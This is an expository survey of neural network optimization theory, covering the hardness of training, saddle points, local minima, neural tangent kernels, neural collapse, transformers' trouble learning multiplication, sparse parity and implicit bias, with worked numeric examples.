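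One weakness of this proof, which Abrahamsen and colleagues acknowledge, is that they chose the network's connections to make training hard. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removes this weakness by using networks with two inputs, one layer of ReLU units, two outputs and every possible connection between neighbouring layers. Training these networks is ∃ℝ-complete even if the data contain only 13 different labels.

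Some neural networks need irrational weights to fit their training data perfectly. Bertschinger and colleagues show that for any irrational algebraic number (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients), such as √2, there is a training set of rational numbers that can be fitted perfectly with weights built from that number and rational numbers, but not with rational weights alone. Because finite decimals are rational, no grid of them contains the perfect fit, however fine the grid.

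This matters less for practical training than it may seem, because training doesn't need exact values for irrational weights such as √2. Networks compute with numbers of 32 bits or fewer, and a rounded weight usually gives nearly the same loss. Neither paper establishes how hard it is to come within a small margin of the lowest loss. Bertschinger and colleagues also point out that specialised programs work well in practice on another ∃ℝ-complete problem, placing the fewest guards needed to see every part of a gallery. Their theorem applies only when the number of examples grows at least in proportion to the number of hidden units. If the hidden units outnumber the examples and no two examples contradict each other, a perfect fit always exists, which is one reason why large networks do better.

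### Exact training in small cases

The problem is in NP when the network has one output instead of two. Bertschinger and colleagues attribute this to a 2018 search method by Raman Arora and colleagues, which finds a global minimum by trying every way the hidden units can switch on and off.

The method removes the obstacles to convexity one at a time. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change the network's function, so every output weight can be taken to be +1 or −1. The method then fixes which examples turn each unit on. Within such a pattern, the output is a linear function of the remaining weights, so the squared error is convex. A standard solver can then find the best weights for that pattern and prove that they are optimal. The lowest loss across all patterns and signs is the global minimum.

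For the nine-weight XOR network, this is feasible. The four inputs have 16 subsets, and a hidden unit can switch on for any of them except the two diagonal pairs, which no straight line separates from the rest. With 14 subsets and two signs per unit, the two units have 28² = 784 combinations, so solving 784 small convex problems is certain to find a perfect fit. Gradient descent failed to find one in most of the runs by Theiss and colleagues.

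The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of hidden units. With 100 examples and two inputs, each unit has up to 9,902 patterns. Two hidden units then give about 390 million convex problems, and 20 give nearly 10⁸⁶, or more than 10⁶⁷ after discarding those that only reorder the units. The method runs in polynomial time only if the numbers of inputs and hidden units both stay fixed while the number of examples grows.

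A convex reformulation removes the dependence on the number of hidden units. Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen showed in 2020 that training a two-layer ReLU network with one output is equivalent to solving a single convex problem, provided that the network has enough hidden units and the loss includes a penalty on large weights. The convex problem has two sets of weights for every pattern, one for each sign, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. For 100 examples with two inputs, the problem has about 59,000 unknowns, which is manageable. With ten inputs, the number of patterns can reach about 3.5 × 10¹³, which makes the full problem too large to solve. A random sample of the patterns can be used instead, but the solution is then guaranteed to be optimal only for the sampled patterns.

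With a second output, fixing the pattern during the pattern search no longer makes the problem convex, because each hidden unit then has two output weights. Rescaling can fix the overall size of these weights but not their ratio, which can take any value, so the outputs still contain products of unknown weights.

For deeper networks, Bertschinger and colleagues cite a method by Daniel Bienstock and colleagues that uses linear programming to train any architecture to within a chosen margin of the optimum. The linear program grows in proportion to the number of examples, but exponentially with the size of the network.

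### Even a stationary point can be hard to find

Finding a local minimum is in general no easier than finding a global one. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) recounts earlier proofs that no method can always find a local minimum in polynomial time unless P = NP. Gradient descent does approximately reach stationary points, which need not be minima.

Fearnley and colleagues consider smooth functions on a bounded region, such as a square. They also count a point on the edge if every downhill direction there leads out of the region. With that addition, a stationary point always exists and is easy to recognise. A search problem of this kind cannot be NP-hard unless some widely held beliefs about NP are wrong, so its difficulty calls for other classes:

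- PLS contains search problems that have a solution because a series of local improvements must eventually stop.
- PPAD contains search problems that have a solution because a path with one end must have another. The path may be exponentially long, so following it can take too much time.
- CLS contains search problems in which one looks for a point where a continuous rule for taking steps stops improving a continuous function.

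Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou, who defined CLS in 2011, conjectured that it was smaller than the overlap of PPAD and PLS. Fearnley and colleagues proved that the two are equal, CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS, and that finding a point where gradient descent stops is as hard as any problem in the class. The search is this hard even for functions of two variables on a square. Given any PPAD problem and any PLS problem, a fast method for finding such points could quickly solve at least one of the two, which experts consider unlikely.

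Fearnley and colleagues encode two problems in one function. They divide the function's square domain into a very fine grid and draw the paths of a PPAD problem on it as channels. The function falls along some stretches of a channel and rises along others. Stationary points appear at the ends of the paths, which are solutions to the PPAD problem, but also wherever a falling stretch meets a rising one, which would make the search too easy. At each of these meeting points they therefore build a labyrinth that encodes a PLS problem and has stationary points only at solutions to that problem. Finding any stationary point in the square therefore solves one of the two problems.

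The theorem assumes that extremely high precision is required. Finding a point where the gradient is small is easy, as the descent lemma showed. In the earlier example with a maximum curvature of 10, gradient descent needs at most 200,000 steps to reach a gradient of length 0.01. Each additional decimal place multiplies this bound by 100, so for 30 decimal places it is 2 × 10⁶¹ steps. The difficulty comes from the number of digits required, and training a network rarely needs more than a few. The functions in the proof are also artificial, and the theorem does not show that the loss of an ordinary network ever looks like them.

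### How saddle points delay gradient descent

A point with a small gradient may lie near a saddle point, and then gradient descent needs time to get away. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, illustrate this with

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

which has a saddle point at (0, 0). With a step size of ¼, each step halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 1.5. The escape runs along x₂, so its length depends on how far from zero x₂ starts. From x₂ = 0.01 it takes 12 steps to reach 1, and from one millionth it takes 35. Only a start at exactly zero leaves the search stuck forever. A random start almost never lands there, and Jason Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient descent with a random start and a small enough step size, if it converges at all, almost never converges to a saddle point of this type.

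One saddle point therefore delays the search only a little, but a series of them can delay it a great deal. Suppose the search first passes a saddle point where the way out is along x₁, and then one where it is along x₂. Near the first, the function is −γx₁² + Lx₂², where γ and L measure how steeply it falls and rises. While x₁ grows, x₂ shrinks, and it may be tiny by the time the search leaves. It must then grow back before the search can leave the second saddle point. Du and colleagues calculate that each escape takes at least (L + γ)/γ times as long as the one before. With the values in their proof, L = 2.718 and γ = 1, the factor is about 3.7, so escaping the tenth saddle point takes more than 100,000 times as long as escaping the first.

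For some smooth functions of d variables, gradient descent from a random start needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with d. In *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, Zuo (2020) constructs a function of only two variables that can also delay gradient descent for an exponential number of steps.

A simple remedy is to add a small random displacement whenever the gradient is nearly zero. Then x₂ no longer has to grow back from a tiny value, and every escape takes about the same time. In simulations with five and ten variables, Du and colleagues found that gradient descent with these displacements left each saddle point after a roughly constant number of steps, while the delays of plain gradient descent kept growing. The noise from small training batches may have a similar effect, but Du and colleagues expect it to work reliably only if the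 noise has some strength in every direction, because noise that never changes x₂ cannot help the search escape along x₂.

This result applies only to gradient descent on specially built functions, while the hardness theorems apply to every method. Du and colleagues note that gradient descent avoids saddle points on some problems with more structure. Neural networks do pass near saddle points during training, often between stages of learning, but the proof does not imply that the resulting delays grow exponentially.

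### Bad local minima in small ReLU networks

Random displacements help a search leave saddle points, but they are too small to move it out of a local minimum. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often gradient descent ends in a bad local minimum. Each network output the sum of its hidden units, ReLU(w₁ · x) + … + ReLU(wₙ · x), and was trained to match a target network of the same form. The target's weight vectors had length 1 and were at right angles to each other. The loss was half the squared error, averaged exactly over normally distributed inputs, so there was no noise from a limited training set. A solution with zero loss existed in every case. For each combination of trained and target network sizes up to 20 units, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points.

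| Units in the target network | Stuck, same number of units | Stuck, one spare unit | Stuck, two or more spare units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |
| 20 | 94% | not tested | not tested |

A failed run might simply have been slow, as with the unsuccessful XOR runs. Safran and Shamir ruled this out with a computer-assisted proof. At each end point, they verified that the gradient was almost zero, that the loss curved upwards in every direction, and that this curvature could not change much nearby. Together these facts imply that a true local minimum lies very close to the end point, within two millionths in their runs. They used exact arithmetic wherever rounding errors could have affected the result.

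At the local minimum in the smallest case, five of the six units point almost exactly in the directions of five target units. The sixth points mostly away from the direction of the remaining target unit, and the other five each make up for a little of what is missing. To reach the perfect solution, the sixth unit would have to turn around, but every small turn raises the loss, so the run gets stuck.

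These minima are not very bad, though. The stuck runs had an average loss of 0.025 with six units and 0.033 with twenty, compared with about 1.0 and 3.4 for a network that always outputs the average of the target values. Relative to that baseline, the stuck networks had removed 97.5% and 99% of the error, which may be enough for many purposes. The experiment is also narrow, because the networks have no biases, all their output weights are fixed at 1, and gradient descent uses no batches or momentum.

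In Safran and Shamir's experiment, giving the network one spare unit beyond the number in the target cut the share of stuck runs from 34.6% to 0.1% for a target with 10 units. With 19 target units, however, 49.1% of runs got stuck despite the spare unit. They found no bad local minima with two or more spare units, but two may also fail for targets larger than those they tested. A large network therefore probably needs a number of spare units that grows with the size of the task.

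## When large networks reach near-zero loss, and when they stall

Practical networks often have far more spare capacity than the few extra hidden units in Safran and Shamir's experiment. An overparameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit its training data, and gradient descent usually brings the training loss of such a network close to zero. (Large language models are an exception, because nobody can predict every next word of a text with certainty.)

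Gradient descent provably brings very wide networks to near-zero loss. The proof is consistent with the hardness results, which concern the worst case for networks that are small compared with their training sets. But the networks it covers learn almost no new features, so it only partly explains why practical networks succeed.

### Why very wide networks fit their data

Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the central idea in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Take a network with one hidden layer of m units,

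f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x)

and start it with random weights of size about 1. The factor 1/√m keeps the output at a moderate size, since the m random contributions partly cancel.

Suppose training has to raise the output for some input by 1. In a layer of m hidden units with output weights of about 1/√m, if every unit's activity shifts by about 1/√m in the helpful direction, the output changes by about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. Each unit therefore has to move less in a wider layer. With 10,000 units, activities of size about 1 shift by only about 0.01.

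Because the weights barely move, the slopes of the output with respect to the weights barely change either. (The slope of a ReLU unit jumps when the unit switches on or off, but few units are close enough to the switching point for a change of 0.01 to matter.) The output is then almost a linear function of the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The model is linear only in the weights, as *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) points out, and can still be a complicated function of the input. Its squared error is convex in the weights, so there are no bad local minima.

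The last step shows how fast the loss falls. Let rᵢ be the error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ on example i, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. *Demystify Optimization and Generalization of Over-parameterized PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2022) sets out the calculation for very small steps. The weights move at the rate −η Σⱼ rⱼ∇f(xⱼ), and multiplying this movement by the slopes for xᵢ gives the change in the error:

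drᵢ/dt = −η Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ rⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ)

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much a step that corrects example j also moves the output for example i. If the slopes stay fixed, so does K, and the loss decays exponentially:

L(t) ≤ L(0) e^(−2ηλt)

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. With two examples and a K whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. When ηt = 1, an error that is equal on both examples has shrunk to 5% of its starting size, while an error that is equal in size but opposite in sign has shrunk to 37%.

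The bound is useful only if λ is positive. λ is zero in the stuck XOR network from earlier, where only the output bias affects the output. All four examples then have the same slopes, and every entry of K is 1, so gradient descent can correct only an error common to all four. The remaining errors are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which add up to zero, so gradient descent leaves the parameters unchanged. In a wide layer with random weights, many units are on for each example, in different combinations, and λ is positive unless some examples are too similar. *The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2021) cites a proof that gradient descent reaches a global minimum if the width grows as a suitable fixed power of the number of training examples.

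In the networks this argument covers, the hidden activities hardly change, so training amounts to least-squares regression on features supplied by the random starting weights. Researchers call this lazy training, as opposed to feature learning, in which the representation changes substantially. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* reports that the linear theory accurately described training in several networks of finite width, including a wide image network, so lazy training does occur, at least approximately, in some finite networks. St-Arnaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, disputes that the hidden activities stay constant in the infinite-width limit. On the standard account, though, the proof does not cover a network that forms new concept directions during training.

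A perfect fit does not show that the network has learned anything about the data. *Neural Tangent Kernel* notes that a reasonably large network can also fit random labels.

### Low-loss paths between solutions

In 2018, two groups, one led by Felix Draxler and the other by Timur Garipov, took pairs of independently trained, ordinary image networks and found curved paths between them in weight space along which the loss stayed low. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), this early work showed that such paths join almost any two solutions, at least for small datasets. Later work extended the finding to transformers, the type of network behind language models.

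The straight line between two solutions is usually a bad route. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) measures how bad by the loss barrier, which is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

barrier = max over t of [L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − (1 − t)L(θ_A) − tL(θ_B)], with t between 0 and 1

For XOR network A and its copy with swapped hidden units, the barrier is 0.5. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), the barrier between two networks tends to vanish if they shared the early part of their training, or if one network's units are first reordered to match the other's.

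A curved path needs no such preparation, and the XOR example shows why spare units make one easy to find. We can add a third hidden unit to network A with an output weight of zero. Its incoming weights then have no effect on the output, so we can change them until the unit is a copy of the first. Next, we gradually shift the output weight from the first unit to the third, which leaves the output unchanged because both units compute the same thing. The first unit's output weight is now zero, so it can replace the second unit in the same way, and the second can then replace the third. This swaps the first two units while keeping the loss at zero throughout.

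With two spare units, there is even a zero-loss path from network A to network B. We set up the hidden units of B with output weights of zero, then lower the output weights of A's units to zero while raising those of B's units to their full size. On the way, the network computes

(1 − t)f_A(x) + t f_B(x)

which fits all four examples for every t. Its output for the new input (0.75, 0.5), however, moves from 0.25 to 0.75. Two networks can therefore lie in the same connected region of low loss and still differ in their representations and in their answers to new inputs.

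How far this connectedness extends is an open question. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) joined pairs of networks trained to add numbers modulo 97. Along the whole path between them, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%, with little variation over ten repetitions. The paper conjectures that all weights with a loss below 0.0015 form a single connected region. Ten successes are modest evidence, especially as the search for paths started only from solutions that training can reach and would therefore miss a small isolated region that training never finds.

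### Neural collapse

Theorists know which representation is globally optimal for one part of a classification network, at least in a simplified model. In 2020, Vardan Papyan and colleagues described a pattern they called neural collapse, which appears in the last hidden layer when training continues long after the network has classified every training example correctly. The activities of all examples in a class converge to the class mean. Measured from the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths, and every pair forms the same angle. The final layer's weights for each class point along that class's mean, so the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

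The angle is the widest possible. For K vectors of length 1 with the same cosine c between every pair, the squared length of their sum is

K + K(K − 1)c

This cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1), and neural collapse reaches that limit. For two classes, the means point in opposite directions. For three, the cosine is −0.5, an angle of 120°. For ten, it is about −0.11, or 96°. For a thousand, the means are almost at right angles.

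Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, explained why training finds this arrangement so reliably. Their model removes every layer except the last. It treats the hidden activity hᵢ of each training example as a free variable, which the search adjusts directly, together with the final weights W and biases b. With H for all the activities together and N for the number of examples, the loss is

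(1/N) Σ CE(Whᵢ + b, yᵢ) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

where CE is the cross-entropy and the other terms penalise large values. The penalties matter because cross-entropy alone would reward ever larger outputs, as in the XOR runs.

The loss is not convex, because it contains the product of W and hᵢ. But Zhu and colleagues proved that if every class has the same number of examples and the activity space has more dimensions than there are classes, every local minimum is global and has the collapsed form. Every other stationary point is a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction. The condition on dimensions guarantees such a direction, because K classes can use at most K dimensions and at least one is left over. Gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to these saddle points, so if it converges, it almost always ends at a collapsed solution.

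Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 with three optimisers, and the last layer collapsed every time, as the model predicts. When they fixed the final weights at the equal-angle arrangement from the start and cut the number of dimensions to the number of classes, the network used over 20% less memory and was no less accurate on new images.

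The choice of loss can change the optimal geometry. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, proved that squared error has no spurious minima in this model either, but its optimum depends more on the details. If the final layer has no biases and there are at least as many dimensions as classes, the class means end up at right angles, so with three classes the cosine between any two means is 0 instead of −0.5. If the penalties are too strong, all the weights and activities are zero at the global minimum.

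The simplified model's main omission is the input. It treats the activities as free variables, so the labels alone determine their geometry. In a network trained to tell cats, dogs and lorries apart, the mean for cats would be exactly as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for lorries. Zhu and colleagues found that large networks collapse even when the labels are random, so collapse doesn't show that a network has learned a meaningful concept. The theorem also doesn't cover how the earlier layers produce the collapsed activities, or whether gradient descent on their weights gets stuck. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the claim of optimality to full networks, but an optimal solution may still be hard to find.

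The result also applies only to training data. *Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2022) shows that several other common losses lead to the same collapsed features, but cites an experiment in which the features of test data did not collapse. The theorem does not cover language models if one treats each possible next word as a class, because there are usually far more words than dimensions and some words are much more common than others.

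### Transformers that fail to learn multiplication

A network with plenty of capacity can stall on multiplying two four-digit numbers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer transformer on 80,800 such problems. The network had to produce the answer directly, one digit at a time, starting with the units. It got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference, nor did using a 12-layer network.

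Most of the errors were in the middle digits of the answer. The table works through one of the paper's examples, 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, and also shows when the network learned each digit.

| Digit, from the right | Sum of products | Carry in | Total | Digit written | In ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1×5 = 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | learned early |
| 2nd | 1×1 + 3×5 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | learned early |
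| 3rd | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 = 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | learned later |
| 4th | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 = 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | never learned |
| 5th | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 = 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | never learned |
| 6th | 3×5 + 8×0 = 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | never learned |
| 7th | 8×5 = 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | never learned |
| 8th | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | learned early |

The fourth digit depends on all ten products in the first four rows, because products in the earlier rows affect the carry. Combining only some of the ten reduces the loss only slightly, since a total that is off by one gives the wrong digit.

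The small transformer did have enough capacity. Bai and colleagues trained the same architecture on examples that at first included the intermediate calculations, and removed a few more of these steps in each pass until only the question and answer remained. This network got every test problem right, so good weights existed that ordinary training had not found. Bai and colleagues conclude that the ordinary network was stuck in a local optimum. This conclusion is uncertain because they base it mainly on the flat loss curves and did not check the curvature, whereas Safran and Shamir did. The failure is also not universal, since they cite an earlier study in which a language model with two billion weights reached 95%.

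Adding a second term to the loss let the two-layer network get 99% of the answers right without writing out any steps. At each answer position, a linear probe predicted the running total (the fourth column of the table) from the network's internal activity, and the added term penalised the probe's squared error. The network learned the digits at the two ends of the number first and worked inwards, learning the sixth digit last. The extra term directly rewarded an intermediate concept that the original loss rewarded only once everything else was in place. However, someone had to know which concept was missing, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy is specific to multiplication.

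Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, attributes the difficulty to the layout of the problem. When the numbers are written in a row, the digits that affect one position of the answer are far apart. Wei instead puts the products of all pairs of binary digits on a two-dimensional grid. At each step, the values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, where each cell keeps the remainder after division by two and passes the carry to the next cell, so every operation involves only neighbouring cells.

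A neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly applies the same local rule to every cell, learned this procedure with 321 weights. After training for 15 seconds on binary numbers of two to six digits, it made no errors in tests on binary numbers of up to 4,096 digits. Spare capacity helped here too. Of 10 runs at each size, 3 learned it with 81 weights, 9 with 161 and all 10 with 321.

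This result is impressive, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Wei's grid already contains all the products, and the training data include the correct next state for every step, so the automaton doesn't have to learn any intermediate quantity on its own. This helps at least as much as the auxiliary loss. The grid layout was also not enough by itself, because small transformers trained on the same grid learned the single steps perfectly but failed to apply them repeatedly. Wei tested only binary numbers.

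*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) tested this more cleanly by keeping decimal digits in a row, giving no intermediate steps, and only putting a space between neighbouring digits. A transformer with 4.8 million weights then got 89% of four-digit products right, compared with 1% without the spaces. Almost all the remaining errors were off by one. The network represented the carry as an angle on a ring, and interventions on this representation showed that the network used it to compute the answer. Layout therefore matters a great deal, as Wei argues, but the numbers don't have to be on a grid. The spaces contain no information about the product, but they may help by giving the network extra positions at which to compute.

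### Three data points that a wide network fails to fit

The 12-layer transformer suggests that extra capacity doesn't always rescue a search, and for a much simpler network there is a proof. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, constructed a training set of three points that gradient descent fails to fit however many hidden units the network has. The points form a V, for instance

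(−0.9, 1), (0, 0.1), (0.9, 1)

Two ReLU units, one for each arm, are enough to fit the points. But if the starting weights are small enough, the network ends up at the best straight-line fit, here the constant 0.7, with errors of −0.3, 0.6 and −0.3.

The trouble begins before the network's output has visibly changed. With tiny weights the output is close to zero for every input, so the gradient depends almost only on the training data. Each hidden unit turns towards a direction that the data determine, and it turns much faster than it grows. Boursier and Flammarion call this early alignment. Many datasets have several such directions, but the V has only one for units with a positive output weight:

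D = ⅓ Σ yₖ(xₖ, 1)

The second coordinate is the bias. For the three points above, D = (0, 0.7), so its slope is zero. All the units that matter align with D and behave like a single unit that is active on all three points. The network is then linear on the training data, and as the units grow, it converges to the least-squares line. Units with negative output weights stay small because at that point they could only raise the loss. No unit is left to form one arm of the V.

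In Boursier and Flammarion's simulation of a similar example, the units had aligned after about 3,000 steps, and the fit was close to the straight line after 6,500 and still there after two million. The proof holds even in the limit of infinite width. Earlier theorems guaranteed that infinitely wide networks of this kind reach a global minimum, but they assumed either smooth activation functions or infinitely many training examples, and without these assumptions the guarantee can fail. As long as some units point in every direction, one of them can always grow to reduce the loss, but early alignment can leave some directions without any units.

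The network in this example avoids the failure if some hidden units start with incoming weights that are large relative to their output weights, because the output weights can then change sign. The proof assumes infinitely small steps on the full training set. Boursier and Flammarion suspect that similar failures are common when there are many more examples than input dimensions. In a more complex example, their network ended up equivalent to 5 units when it needed 8. Larger starting weights would avoid the problem but lead to lazy training. The alignment that causes this failure also gives the network a simple representation, with few distinct directions, and Boursier and Flammarion expect that such a network may still do well on new data.

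### Sparse parity

In the V-shaped example, the gradient is informative but leads to the wrong place. In other problems it contains almost no information about the right feature. The standard example is sparse parity, a larger version of XOR. The input consists of n random numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of them, and the network has to find out which k. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) defines the task as

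χ_S(x) = product of xᵢ over all i in S

where S is the unknown set of k relevant inputs. Partial knowledge of S is useless for predicting the label. If k = 3 and a network has found two of the three inputs, their product still agrees with the label exactly half the time, because the third input is random. There is no reward for getting closer.

The same is true of the gradient. For a suitable loss, the slope for a weight θᵢ has one part that does not depend on S and one part that does. Up to sign, the second part is the average of

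χ_S(x) · ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ

over random inputs, which is the correlation between the label and the slope of the network's output. Different parities are completely uncorrelated with each other, so no function can correlate strongly with many of them. If the mean square of ∂f/∂θᵢ is at most 1, its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. There are C(n, k) possible sets S, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from n. The mean square of the useful part, averaged over these sets, is therefore at most

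1/C(n, k)

which is the bound that *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) proves.

With 50 inputs of which three are relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and the useful part of the slope, the signal, has a typical size of at most 1/140, or about 0.007. If the slopes for single examples vary by about 1, a batch needs roughly 20,000 examples before the signal is as large as the noise. With ten relevant inputs out of 100, the signal's typical size is at most 0.00000024, and the batch would need about 17 trillion examples. A wider network has more slopes, but the same bound applies to each of them.

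The training data contain enough information to identify the relevant inputs. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) notes that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, can recover them, typically from only slightly more than n examples. The information is in the exact combination of many examples, and averaging slopes loses it. Gaussian elimination fails, however, if even a few labels are wrong. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* reports that, with such errors, the number of steps any method needs is believed to grow roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, and that stochastic gradient descent comes close to this limit. For small k, stochastic gradient descent eventually finds the right inputs.

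Parity is hard for gradient descent partly because the inputs are uniformly random. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) changes part of the input distribution depending on which inputs are relevant, and proves that the first gradient step then singles those inputs out. Suppose, for instance, that three inputs are relevant, and that they are always equal in half the examples, while the other half remains uniformly random. The label equals each of the three inputs in the altered half and is uncorrelated with each of them in the random half, so each has a correlation of 0.5 with the label over the whole training set. The rule is unchanged, but a network that has found only one of the relevant inputs can now predict the label better than chance.

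## How gradient descent chooses among equally good solutions

The smallest problem with many exact solutions has two weights and one training example. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only example is the input (1, 2) with a target of 5. The loss is

L(w) = ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)²

and it is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The solutions (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5) all fit the example, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 5, 1 and 0. The loss doesn't favour any of them, so the prediction depends on how the search moves. Researchers call the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well its implicit bias.

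### The nearest solution

The gradient of this loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2). It is always a multiple of the training input, (1, 2), so gradient descent can move only along that direction. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, it moves to (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), and converges to (1, 2), halving the remaining distance with each step.

The direction (1, 2) is perpendicular to the line of solutions, so (1, 2) is the point on the line closest to the origin. Its Euclidean norm, √(w₁² + w₂²), is about 2.24, the smallest of all the solutions. The norm is 2.5 for (0, 2.5) and 5 for (5, 0). A search that starts at (3, 0) ends instead at (3.4, 0.8), the solution closest to (3, 0).

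The same holds for a linear model with any number of weights. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, give a short proof that if gradient descent converges to an exact fit, it converges to the one nearest its start. Every step is a combination of training inputs, and such a combination is perpendicular to every direction in which the weights could move without changing the fit. The part of the weights that the data do not constrain therefore keeps its starting value. (Adam and Muon can end elsewhere.)

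Stopping early adds a further bias. If training stops at (0.75, 1.5), the weights are those that minimise the loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = 1.67. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) use this idea to measure implicit bias in deep networks, because rigorous results mostly cover simple models. They look for the penalty whose slope would cancel the downhill slope of the loss at the stopping point. Here the downhill slope is (1.25, 2.5), so they would solve (1.25, 2.5) = λ(0.75, 1.5). The method recovered the known effect of early stopping, and they also applied it in deep networks to dropout, which switches off random units during training. It works only if someone first proposes a suitable family of penalties.

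### How squaring the weights leads to a sparse solution

Now suppose each weight is written as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and gradient descent adjusts u₁ and u₂. This is a small two-layer network in which a hidden unit multiplies each input by uᵢ and the output layer multiplies the result by uᵢ again. Researchers call it a diagonal linear network. It can still represent every solution with non-negative weights.

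Write r for the error w₁ + 2w₂ − 5. With very small steps, u₁ changes at the rate −2ru₁ and u₂ at the rate −4ru₂. The chain rule then gives

dw₁/dt = 2u₁ × (−2ru₁) = −4rw₁

dw₂/dt = 2u₂ × (−4ru₂) = −8rw₂

Each weight now changes in proportion to its own size, and the relative growth of w₂ is always twice that of w₁. When w₁ has grown by a factor of k, w₂ has grown by a factor of k². If both start at 0.0001, then

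w₂/0.0001 = (w₁/0.0001)², and so w₁ = √(0.0001·w₂)

This curve meets the line of solutions at about (0.016, 2.49). By then w₁ has grown 158-fold and w₂ about 25,000-fold.

The end point is almost sparse, meaning that many of its weights (here, one of two) are close to zero. Among the non-negative solutions, (0, 2.5) has the smallest sum w₁ + w₂, and gradient descent ends closer to it when the starting values are smaller. More layers strengthen the effect. With three layers, where wᵢ = uᵢ³, the same start leads to about (0.0007, 2.5).

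An implicit bias helps on new data only when it suits the rule that generated the data. A sparse solution is a good guess if only a few inputs matter. If the true rule is 2.5x₂, the squared model nearly finds it from a single example, while the plain model is far off. If the true rule is instead x₁ + 2x₂, the plain model is exactly right.

Real training takes finite steps, but earlier theory for networks with more than two layers mostly treated infinitely small ones. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove that gradient descent with finite steps ends at the point that infinitely small steps would reach from a different start, and that the distance between the two starts is at most proportional to the largest step size. In the two-weight example, a step size of 0.01 leads to about (0.019, 2.49), which infinitely small steps would reach from roughly (0.00008, 0.00004). The result also covers stochastic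 gradient descent. It requires small steps, though their experiments suggest that the limit on step size is stricter than necessary.

### Lazy training and feature learning

The size of the starting weights can switch a network from one bias to the other. A test of this with the two-weight example should use a model whose output starts at zero, whatever the size of the starting weights. Writing wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², with u and v equal at the start, achieves this and also allows negative weights. For infinitely small steps, the formulas that Bartolomaeus and Rauhut quote for this model give the following end points.

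| Starting value of every u² and v² | Final (w₁, w₂) | Growth of u₂ during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | (0.016, 2.49) | 158-fold |
| 0.01 | (0.16, 2.42) | 16-fold |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 56% |
| 100 | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.5% |

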